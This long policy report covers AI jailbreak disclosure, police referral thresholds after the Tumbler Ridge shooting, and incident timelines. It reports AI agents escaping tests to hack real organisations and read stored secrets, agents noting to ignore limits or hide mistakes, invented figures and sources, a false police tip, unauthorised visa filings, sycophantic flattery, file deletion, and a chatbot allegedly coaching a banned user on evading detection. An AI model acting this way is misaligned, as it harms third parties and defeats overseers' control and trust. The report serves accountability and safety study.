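A severity scale is of little use if reports don't arrive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere to report them, that existing channels usually bind them to secrecy, and that developers grade the reports themselves. Both men have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

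Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI instead gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

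OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through bounty programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic grades submissions with an internal rubric, and participants may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

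Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly too far when they say that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely. But the document does not commit Anthropic to replying, grading the jailbreak or giving a date for a repair, so a finder who uses the form may learn no more than Barton-Cooper did from SpaceXAI.

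Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. The finder may tell other affected developers and may publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the June order, since the biological programme remained closed. Another, better reason may be that defenders can use a published software vulnerability to repair their systems, while no equivalent repair would protect the public from a pathogen. That justifies keeping dangerous answers secret, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed or how long it took to fix.

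Secrecy also stops warnings from spreading. If a technique works on several companies' models, the bounty agreements don't make clear whether someone who reports it to one company may tell the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also lead developers to ignore reports, but they don't show that it did in any particular case.

Google has a different objection. It doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the technique that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. Even if repairs take as long as Google says, it would still need a description of the technique to begin one.

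### Proposals for a clearing house

In the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, they propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would:

- take in reports from users and researchers;
- grade them all against one standard;
- tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo;
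- pay and credit the finders, and publish how long each model's developer takes to repair jailbreaks.

The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. Longpre and Appel (2025) had already proposed something similar in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which presents a 34-author paper. They recommended a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected. They warned that without these, many researchers report nothing or tell only one of the affected companies.

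In July 2026, the FLARE-AI project released an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and note that it depends on developers choosing to take part.

CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and authorise publication. Government experts could use classified information about attackers, and under this system they would have answered the main technical question about Fable 5 before the order went out. But a government that uses jailbreaks itself, or is in a dispute with the developer, isn't a neutral grader. Researchers outside the United States may also hesitate to send it their findings.

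Either kind of clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for the world's most capable models, and anyone who broke in could use all of them at once. The staff could reduce this risk by deleting the working prompts after each fix and keeping only the grade, dates and a general description. Developers would then lose examples they could use to train classifiers.

### How fast do testers find jailbreaks, and how fast can developers fix them?

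The time needed to find a universal jailbreak has varied widely in 2026. In January, CNAS reports, nobody found one in more than 1,700 hours of attempts against Anthropic's defences. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. When it tested Fable 5, it developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. That jailbreak was presumably narrower, since Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5.

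The institute's testers are unusually skilled, so their speed doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could do. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a better indication by estimating what a low-effort attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

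| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for all the subjects tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The last two results apply only to the attacks FAR.AI used. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that did make GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Techniques also carry over unevenly between vendors. Attacks that worked on two of the models in the table failed on the other two, whose developers already had working defences. An attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's, so a warning is most useful to the companies with the weakest safeguards.

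Evidence on repair is much more limited. Google's view that repairs take a long time conflicts with *Rapid Response* by Peng, Michael and colleagues, a 2024 experiment on blocking a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The researchers took one example of each type of attack, automatically generated many similar ones and trained a filter on them. The best filter cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same types of attack, and by a factor of more than 15 for attacks that differed more from the examples.

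That result covers the attacks of 2024, and the events of 2026 show its limits. A developer may block one class of attack quickly, but then someone invents another, as the UK institute did in February. Google is therefore right that making models robust in general is long-term work, but that is no reason to leave a reported technique unfixed in the meantime. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known class that other developers were already running a defence against.

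The repair of Fable 5 is the only one in these accounts with usable dates. Anthropic had a new classifier trained, tested and approved within 18 days of the order. That period includes negotiations with the government, so the technical work may have taken much less time. It may also have gone faster than usual, because the company's most powerful product was offline and senior staff worked on little else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that outsiders can't see how quickly developers respond, so there is no average to compare it with.

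Even then, "fixed" meant blocked in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the few answers that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A developer can also suspend an account that keeps trying, so a repair should be judged together with the monitoring that accompanies it.

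### Does a 90-day window fit?

The 90-day disclosure window for software vulnerabilities is a poor fit for a jailbreak of a hosted model. Other people may find the same technique for $58, the developer may be able to block it within days, and users don't need to install a fix.

A shorter window would help with the first two problems but not the third. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that extracts instructions for a nerve agent, and the developer ignores her for 90 days. If this were a software vulnerability, she could publish the details, and that threat makes vendors act. But a responsible researcher would never publish this jailbreak, because the details would help attackers and protect nobody, so a developer that understands this can miss the deadline without fearing publication.

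The solution is to set separate dates for disclosing that a jailbreak exists and how it works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has repaired the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. The researcher could then announce on a fixed date that a named model had a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, say how severe it was, and report that the developer had not repaired it. This would embarrass the developer without giving anyone the technique, so the threat of disclosure would be believable again. The remaining risk is that the announcement would tell attackers which model to try.

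It should also be clear which jailbreaks the window covers. Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible jailbreak. A deadline can therefore sensibly require developers to block one reported technique and its close variants, but not to make a model impossible to jailbreak. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of severe weaknesses that have a specific, feasible fix, among which it counts universal jailbreaks, and treats most other problems with a model's behaviour separately.

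When a technique works on several companies' models, the companies need to share one disclosure date. Suppose a researcher tells three developers on the same day and sets a 30-day window. The first blocks the technique on day 5, the second on day 20, and the third never answers. If the first developer announced its fix on day 5, it would alert attackers to a technique that still worked on the other two models. A shared embargo requires it to wait until day 30, when the researcher names all three developers and reports which have fixed their models. The method has to stay secret even then, because it still works on the third model. If one of the affected models is available for download, the method may have to stay secret for as long as people keep using old copies.

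## When should misuse by a user be reported to the police or government?

A user may be able to plan a shooting with a chatbot's help without a jailbreak. The developer then has no malfunction to fix, but it has to decide whether to tell the police. AI incident laws rarely cover this decision. SB 53's 24-hour rule, for example, applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a user's violent plans usually aren't one. Developers have mostly set their own thresholds for reporting users to the police.

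### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process with five steps:

1. **Flag:** automated systems scan conversations and account behaviour for signs of violence.
2. **Human review:** trained staff read the flagged exchange in context and look for patterns over time.
3. **Suspension:** if the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, along with any others the person holds. The user can appeal.
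4. **Risk assessment:** in a small share of cases, investigators judge the danger against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. **Referral:** if the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

In ordinary usage, a threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and seems able to carry it out, and imminent if the attack could come soon. The policy doesn't define either word, and suspension is the only step for which it specifies how quickly to act.

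In October 2026 OpenAI announced milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

Suspending a user stops the product from helping them, but the company also loses sight of the user, who can open another account or move to a competitor. A pause partly avoids this problem. Reviewers may never get more evidence than they have on the day of the ban, so they should decide then whether to make a referral.

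Other developers publish less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to the police to prevent serious harm to anyone, but finds no public account of who decides, how fast or by what threshold. He also describes a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, which found that Anthropic, Baidu and Meta all tell users in detail what they may not do but say little about who responds when someone breaks the rules. When the researchers asked Baidu's chatbot about threats of violence, its answer described real-time review by human moderators. The service's English-language terms allow Baidu's operating company to review conversations but don't require it to.

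### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the secondary school. She wounded 27 others before killing herself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags her ChatGPT account; staff review it and close it, but don't tell the police |
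| 10 February 2026 | The attack |
| After her name becomes public | OpenAI finds that she had a second account and gives it to the police |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI promises Canada changes to its referral process |
| April 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologises for not alerting the police |
| 21 September 2026 | British Columbia sues OpenAI and Altman |
| 3 December 2026 | A judge rules that most of the conversations can become public |
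| 11 February 2027 | Hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the lawsuits |

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the June decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying that reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side.

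About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes an amended complaint of 8 December, which alleges that OpenAI's investigations team twice recommended a referral and that the company refused both times because it feared for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies this and says Altman took no part in the decision.

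Whether or not the alleged motive played a role here, developers have a real conflict of interest, because a developer that reports a user may have to hand over conversations that also show what its product said. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes ChatGPT engaging with the attacker's fantasies for more than a year.

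The second account is harder for OpenAI to explain than the original judgement. O'Leary says the company already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, and it missed her. The complaint alleges that she told ChatGPT why OpenAI had closed her first account, which would have shown that she was a banned user, and that the chatbot then advised her on avoiding detection.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports OpenAI's claim that her use fell by over 90% after she complained about newer versions of ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The refusals are good evidence that the safeguards often worked within individual conversations. They are also awkward for OpenAI's defence, because so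 many refusals for one person could have prompted another human review.

### What OpenAI changed, and where the lawsuits stand

A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. O'Leary says that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it closed in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags a conversation.

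If a company changes its reporting threshold without reviewing old cases, the change protects only against people flagged afterwards. According to the letter, OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already closed. Doing so might have brought this account to the police in time, depending on when each change took effect. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the minister asked OpenAI to review everything it had flagged in the past year. He later said the company would do so, but OpenAI didn't confirm this to BetaKit, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

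Survivors, victims' families, school staff and British Columbia are suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company makes a similar argument in Florida about a 2025 university shooting. The San Francisco court has not ruled on OpenAI's liability, and the allegations are unproven.

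### Waiting for an imminent threat

A developer that waits for signs that an attack is close may see them too late or not at all, because a person planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot the date. According to the Tumbler Ridge complaint, the attacker's last conversation with ChatGPT was about the timing of school shootings and took place on the day of the attack, so a review that took even one day would have finished too late to act on it.

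Even an explicit threat can take days to reach the police. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes a user who threatened on 29 July to bomb the company's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic told the police the next day. The offices were closed and no attack came, but if the threat had been real, the report would have arrived after the explosion. In August another user, who later said he had been joking, wrote on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Brinsa reports that the police heard about it at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday.

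Anthropic has reported at least nine threats against its people and offices to the San Francisco police in 2026, five of them made in conversations with Claude or customer support. In some cases its own security staff doubted the threat. That looks like a lower threshold than OpenAI applied in June 2025, though a company may also be quicker to report threats against itself than threats against strangers. Anthropic does report some threats against strangers, and in Florida, deputies arrested a woman after the company passed on her messages about shooting up a sheriff's office.

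A developer should report a threat to the police if it is credible, and should use its imminence only to decide how quickly to report it. A believable threat with no date leaves time for a careful review and a written report. If the threat is for this afternoon, the developer should phone the police before the review is finished. If a threat must be both "credible and imminent" before the developer contacts anyone, believable threats with no date are never reported.

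### How many innocent people a test would flag

One argument for a high reporting threshold is that users planning attacks are so rare that even an accurate test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and an automated test catches 90% of planners while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the test would flag 0.9 planners on average and about 1,000 innocent people. If the developer sent every flag straight to the police, fewer than one report in 1,000 would concern a real planner.

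Human review is meant to correct this ratio. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 100 million users and that each later step keeps 90% of the planners and dismisses 99% of the innocent people who reach it.

| After this step | Planners still under suspicion | Innocent users still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 100 | About 100 million |
| Automated flag | 90 | 100,000 |
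| Human review | 81 | 1,000 |
| Detailed risk assessment | 73 | 10 |

The last row is too optimistic because it depends on each step making its mistakes independently. Every step relies on the same conversation, so a novelist's draft that fools the software may also fool the reviewer. If the detailed assessment added nothing, the police would receive reports on about 12 innocent people for every planner. Each step also misses some planners and takes time.

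Still, a report with a one-in-13 chance of being about a real planner is worth sending if the police can check it quietly, but much harder to justify if they send armed officers to a teenager's home. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond, which the developer doesn't control and may not know, especially in another country.

OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. That is about one referral for every four million users, based on the 800 million weekly users Altman claimed in 2025. This rate doesn't show whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. Outsiders would learn most from the number of flags at each step, the time from flag to referral,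 and how often the police found a real danger.

Fear of being reported to the police may also stop people with violent thoughts from discussing them with a chatbot, so they never see its advice to get help. The best evidence for this worry comes from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states before and after they required therapists to warn potential victims, and estimated that these laws raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have become less open, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is based on state totals, so other differences between states could explain part of it. A chatbot's users may also react differently from a therapist's patients.

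### What therapists and banks have to report

OpenAI told the court that it lacks a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which originated in a California case. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him briefly and released him, nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. A later statute limited therapists' liability to cases involving a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

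Banks have a much lower threshold for reporting. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury when it suspects that a transaction above a certain size, usually $5,000, involves a crime.

| | Therapist in California | US bank | OpenAI's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Serious threat of violence against an identifiable person | Suspected crime, usually involving at least $5,000 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
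| **Who hears** | The potential victim and the police | The Treasury's financial crimes unit | The police |
| **Deadline** | 24 hours for the report to the police | 30 days from detection, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect; a phone call at once in urgent cases | None stated |
| **Required by law?** | Yes | Yes | No |

The therapist's rule might not have required a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of the attacker's messages never mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. If that is right, she may not have threatened an identifiable person in the legal sense. OpenAI's revised policy doesn't require an explicit target, so in this respect it is broader than the duty OpenAI denies having. Canadian law is a little broader than California's. In 1999, Canada's Supreme Court allowed disclosure of confidential information when an identifiable person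 or group faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A group could include the pupils of a particular school, but the ruling only permits a warning and doesn't require one.

Therapists also know their patients, while a reviewer at an AI company has only text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. But that text is a longer and more exact record than a therapist's memory.

The banking rule already separates credibility from speed, since any reasonable suspicion leads to a report but only urgent cases need a phone call. Reports also go to analysts instead of a local police station, so a mistaken one rarely leads to a police visit. The drawback is the volume of reports, with financial firms filing more than four million a year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, the police followed up on a median of about 4% of them. The rest aren't necessarily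 useless, because investigators can search them later, but a threat to shoot people next week needs prompt attention.

The EU comes closer to a general duty for online services. Under its Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must "promptly" inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that hasn't happened yet but is likely to. The rule doesn't require the threat to be imminent, and it doesn't set a deadline in hours. Legislators wrote it with online platforms in mind, and it applies less clearly to private conversations with a chatbot.

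### Espionage and weapons

A developer has to guess less when the misuse is a cyberattack, because the commands a user sends through the model can themselves be the crime. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases.

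| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Detected suspicious activity and began to investigate |
| The next ten days | Closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities |
| 13 November 2025 | Published an account |

Anthropic acted before it understood the whole operation. Closing accounts one by one can alert the attackers, who may then hide their remaining ones, but leaving the accounts open would have let the break-ins continue. The public report doesn't say when each victim or authority was told, so outsiders can't tell whether an organisation learned of the attack within hours or after more than a week. That delay matters more here than in a case like Tumbler Ridge because an organisation that hears early can shut out the intruders, change its passwords and look for stolen data. The public could wait two months for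 a report because the organisations at risk were warned separately.

The decision to report a suspected chemical or biological weapon should not depend on whether an attack is imminent. Preparation may take months, and the developer's best chance to help prevent an attack may come at the start. The possible harm also justifies a referral on weaker evidence, which is why the pre-harm triggers described earlier require immediate escalation of expert-level help with such a weapon.

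There is little public evidence to test this on. AI's role in the alleged ricin plot in India, mentioned earlier, remains unconfirmed. If a model did play a part in such a plot, its developer might see only a few questions that a chemistry student could also ask. The developer would do better to report them to a government body with weapons experts than to local police, and to arrange a contact there in advance.

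## How fast have developers found, contained and reported incidents so far?

In the few cases with usable dates, developers often took weeks or months to notice an incident, but told victims within days of noticing it. Most of these cases are from 2026. Many began in testing or internal use, but they matter here because the models reached outsiders or because the company was slow to notice.

| Incident | Setting | Began | Detected | Contained | Victim or authority told | Made public |
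|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Deployment | Unknown | January 2025, by outside researchers | May 2025 | No known victim | 11 June 2025 |
| GPT-4o update flatters ChatGPT users | Deployment | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27–29 April | Unknown | 27 April |
| Grok makes sexualised images without consent | Deployment | Late December 2025 | Unknown | Partly on 9 and 14 January 2026 | Unknown | From the start |
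| GPT-5.6 deletes users' files | Deployment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 12 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | Testing | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 23 July | 27 July, but one not reached | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Testing | 8 July 2026 | 19 July | 19–29 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Agents act against real people in a UK government test | Testing | Unknown | 28 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
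| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with messages | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September 2026, by outside researchers |
| Six further OpenAI cases | Testing | October 2025 for one, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | Testing or internal use | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Unknown | 7 October | 9 October |
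| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | Testing | May and August 2026 | Late September | Unknown | 8 October | 9 October |

"Testing" here includes training. The table omits the Fable 5 jailbreak, the Tumbler Ridge account and the 2025 espionage campaign. Earlier sections give the dates of all three.

### Released products

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas, and by Sunday the company agreed that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

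According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because its other tests and users' ratings looked good. If the testers' remarks count as detection, OpenAI detected the problem before the incident began.

The Grok images were easy to detect because users posted them publicly on X, which belongs to the same company as Grok. The company limited image generation on X to paying users on 9 January 2026. On 14 January, about two weeks after the images began to spread, it announced a block on undressing real people. At the peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour, each day of delay would have added about 160,000 images. The delay did permanent damage because nobody can delete every copy of such an image.

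EchoLeak was a security flaw that could have let an outsider obtain data from a company through its AI assistant. The security firm Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. The fix took at least 90 days, the full length of Project Zero's standard window. Microsoft took that long even though it could repair the product on its own servers, so central control doesn't guarantee a fast fix. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

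The last deployed case is much less well documented. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a monitor that collects news reports, describes the model deleting several developers' files and whole databases. People can notice a missing database themselves, but they may need days to learn that others have the same problem, and the model's developer may need longer to connect their complaints.

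### OpenAI's July incident

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed public timeline of an AI incident. It covers the hacking test described earlier, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI received several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | In early July the leaders in charge of incident response still don't know how significant this is |
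| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity on the research network | Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A server fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI takes it offline, adds restrictions and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | On 17 July OpenAI asks whether the break-in affected OpenAI's own data |
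| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and identifies its agents' role the next day |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. OpenAI detected the incident 11 days later. By then it had had warning signs for 54 days, starting with the first team's observation in May.

Agents set off the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Without that attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the agents to the break-in.

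Hugging Face contained its part of the incident six days before OpenAI noticed anything. The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. By then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, which OpenAI could not undo. OpenAI's later containment protected its own systems and possible future victims.

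Triage can give an incident time to get worse, as it did after the June alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on a Sunday, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained further control of OpenAI's infrastructure. Stopping a test wastes some computing time and delays a result. The containment rule given earlier justifies acting on weak evidence when containment causes very little disruption, so the staff who received the alert had a good case for pausing the test while they investigated. That is easier to see in hindsight, because hacking tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity.

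Containment also continued after the first stop. OpenAI had shut down the workloads using that family of models by 23 July, ended all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Containment therefore took either less than six hours or ten days, depending on whether it is measured to the first stop or the last shutdown.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is now writing rules that assign a severity level and a required response to particular kinds of model behaviour, and that specify who may pause or end the affected work. Such rules could have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the monitoring tool raised an alert and people investigated it but didn't stop the test.

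### OpenAI's later disclosures

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases.

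The company published that framework on 16 September with six more cases, all from training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes them:

- a model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal limits, which happened 27 times;
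- another model wrote notes telling itself to hide mistakes;
- a model used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find the figures it wanted and invented them;
- a model made up a source for an answer;
- agents used an internal software store to exchange messages;
- agents uploaded files to public websites although their task limited them to local files.

Forlini's account gives a rough starting date for only one case, the invented source. It happened more than once, first in October 2025, about 11 months before publication. Without the date an employee noticed it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI spent most of that time unaware of the problem or deciding whether to publish it. They also can't check whether OpenAI would have met its new disclosure targets of 6 and 12 business days.

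### Anthropic's reviews

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on Thursday 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its hacking tests that day, after finding signs that models had reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April.

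Anthropic told the organisations on Monday and the public on Thursday 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, so a person reading a few hundred at random would probably have missed them all. A systematic search found them in two days, so the main obstacle to earlier detection was that nobody had searched the records in this way, not that they were too hard to search.

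In one of these incidents, the period of harm was much shorter than the delay. A model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and the registry's security system removed it after about an hour. By then, fifteen computers had downloaded and run it. Only an automatic safeguard could have acted quickly enough to protect those computers, and the developer was lucky that the registry had one.

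AI developers, like drug companies, supply the dates that outsiders use to judge them. It is still uncertain whether 23 July is the right date for detection. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asks again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen odd network traffic before that day, which Anthropic's first reply did not address. If anyone had, part of the apparent detection delay would be a delay in responding.

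Anthropic then searched much more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that this brought the total to four cases, all in tests built by the same partner. This is mildly reassuring about break-ins of that kind. But reviewers can miss behaviour they aren't looking for, and different kinds of behaviour came to light a few weeks later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes models that submitted forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Two of the cases have usable dates.

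In the first incident, a model was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent a made-up witness report to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked the message as spam, so no detective saw it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

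In the second, a model filed visa applications on the State Department's live website. According to Hoefer, it was supposed to use a practice copy of the form. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them, according to Curi and colleagues. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that the institute traced 19 unauthorised actions in a hacking test to two companies' models. It identified the incident on 28 July and announced it a week later. The incident suggests that specialist testers face this difficulty too, not only companies with products to sell.

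### Where the time went

Four of the incidents have all three dates needed to separate how long the developer took to notice from how long it then took to tell someone. The figures for the visa applications assume that "late September" means 21 to 30 September.

| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to first notice | Share of the time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 days | 1 day | 92% |
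| Anthropic's break-ins, earliest case | 85–114 days | 3 days | 97% |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 89% |
| Visa application in May | 113–152 days | 8–17 days | 87–95% |
| Visa applications in August | 21–60 days | 8–17 days | 55–88% |

Detection took most of the time in every row. If each company had reported the incident one day after detecting it, Hugging Face would have heard no sooner and the three organisations would have heard two days sooner. The police would have heard on 29 September instead of 7 October, cutting the total wait from 81 days to 73.

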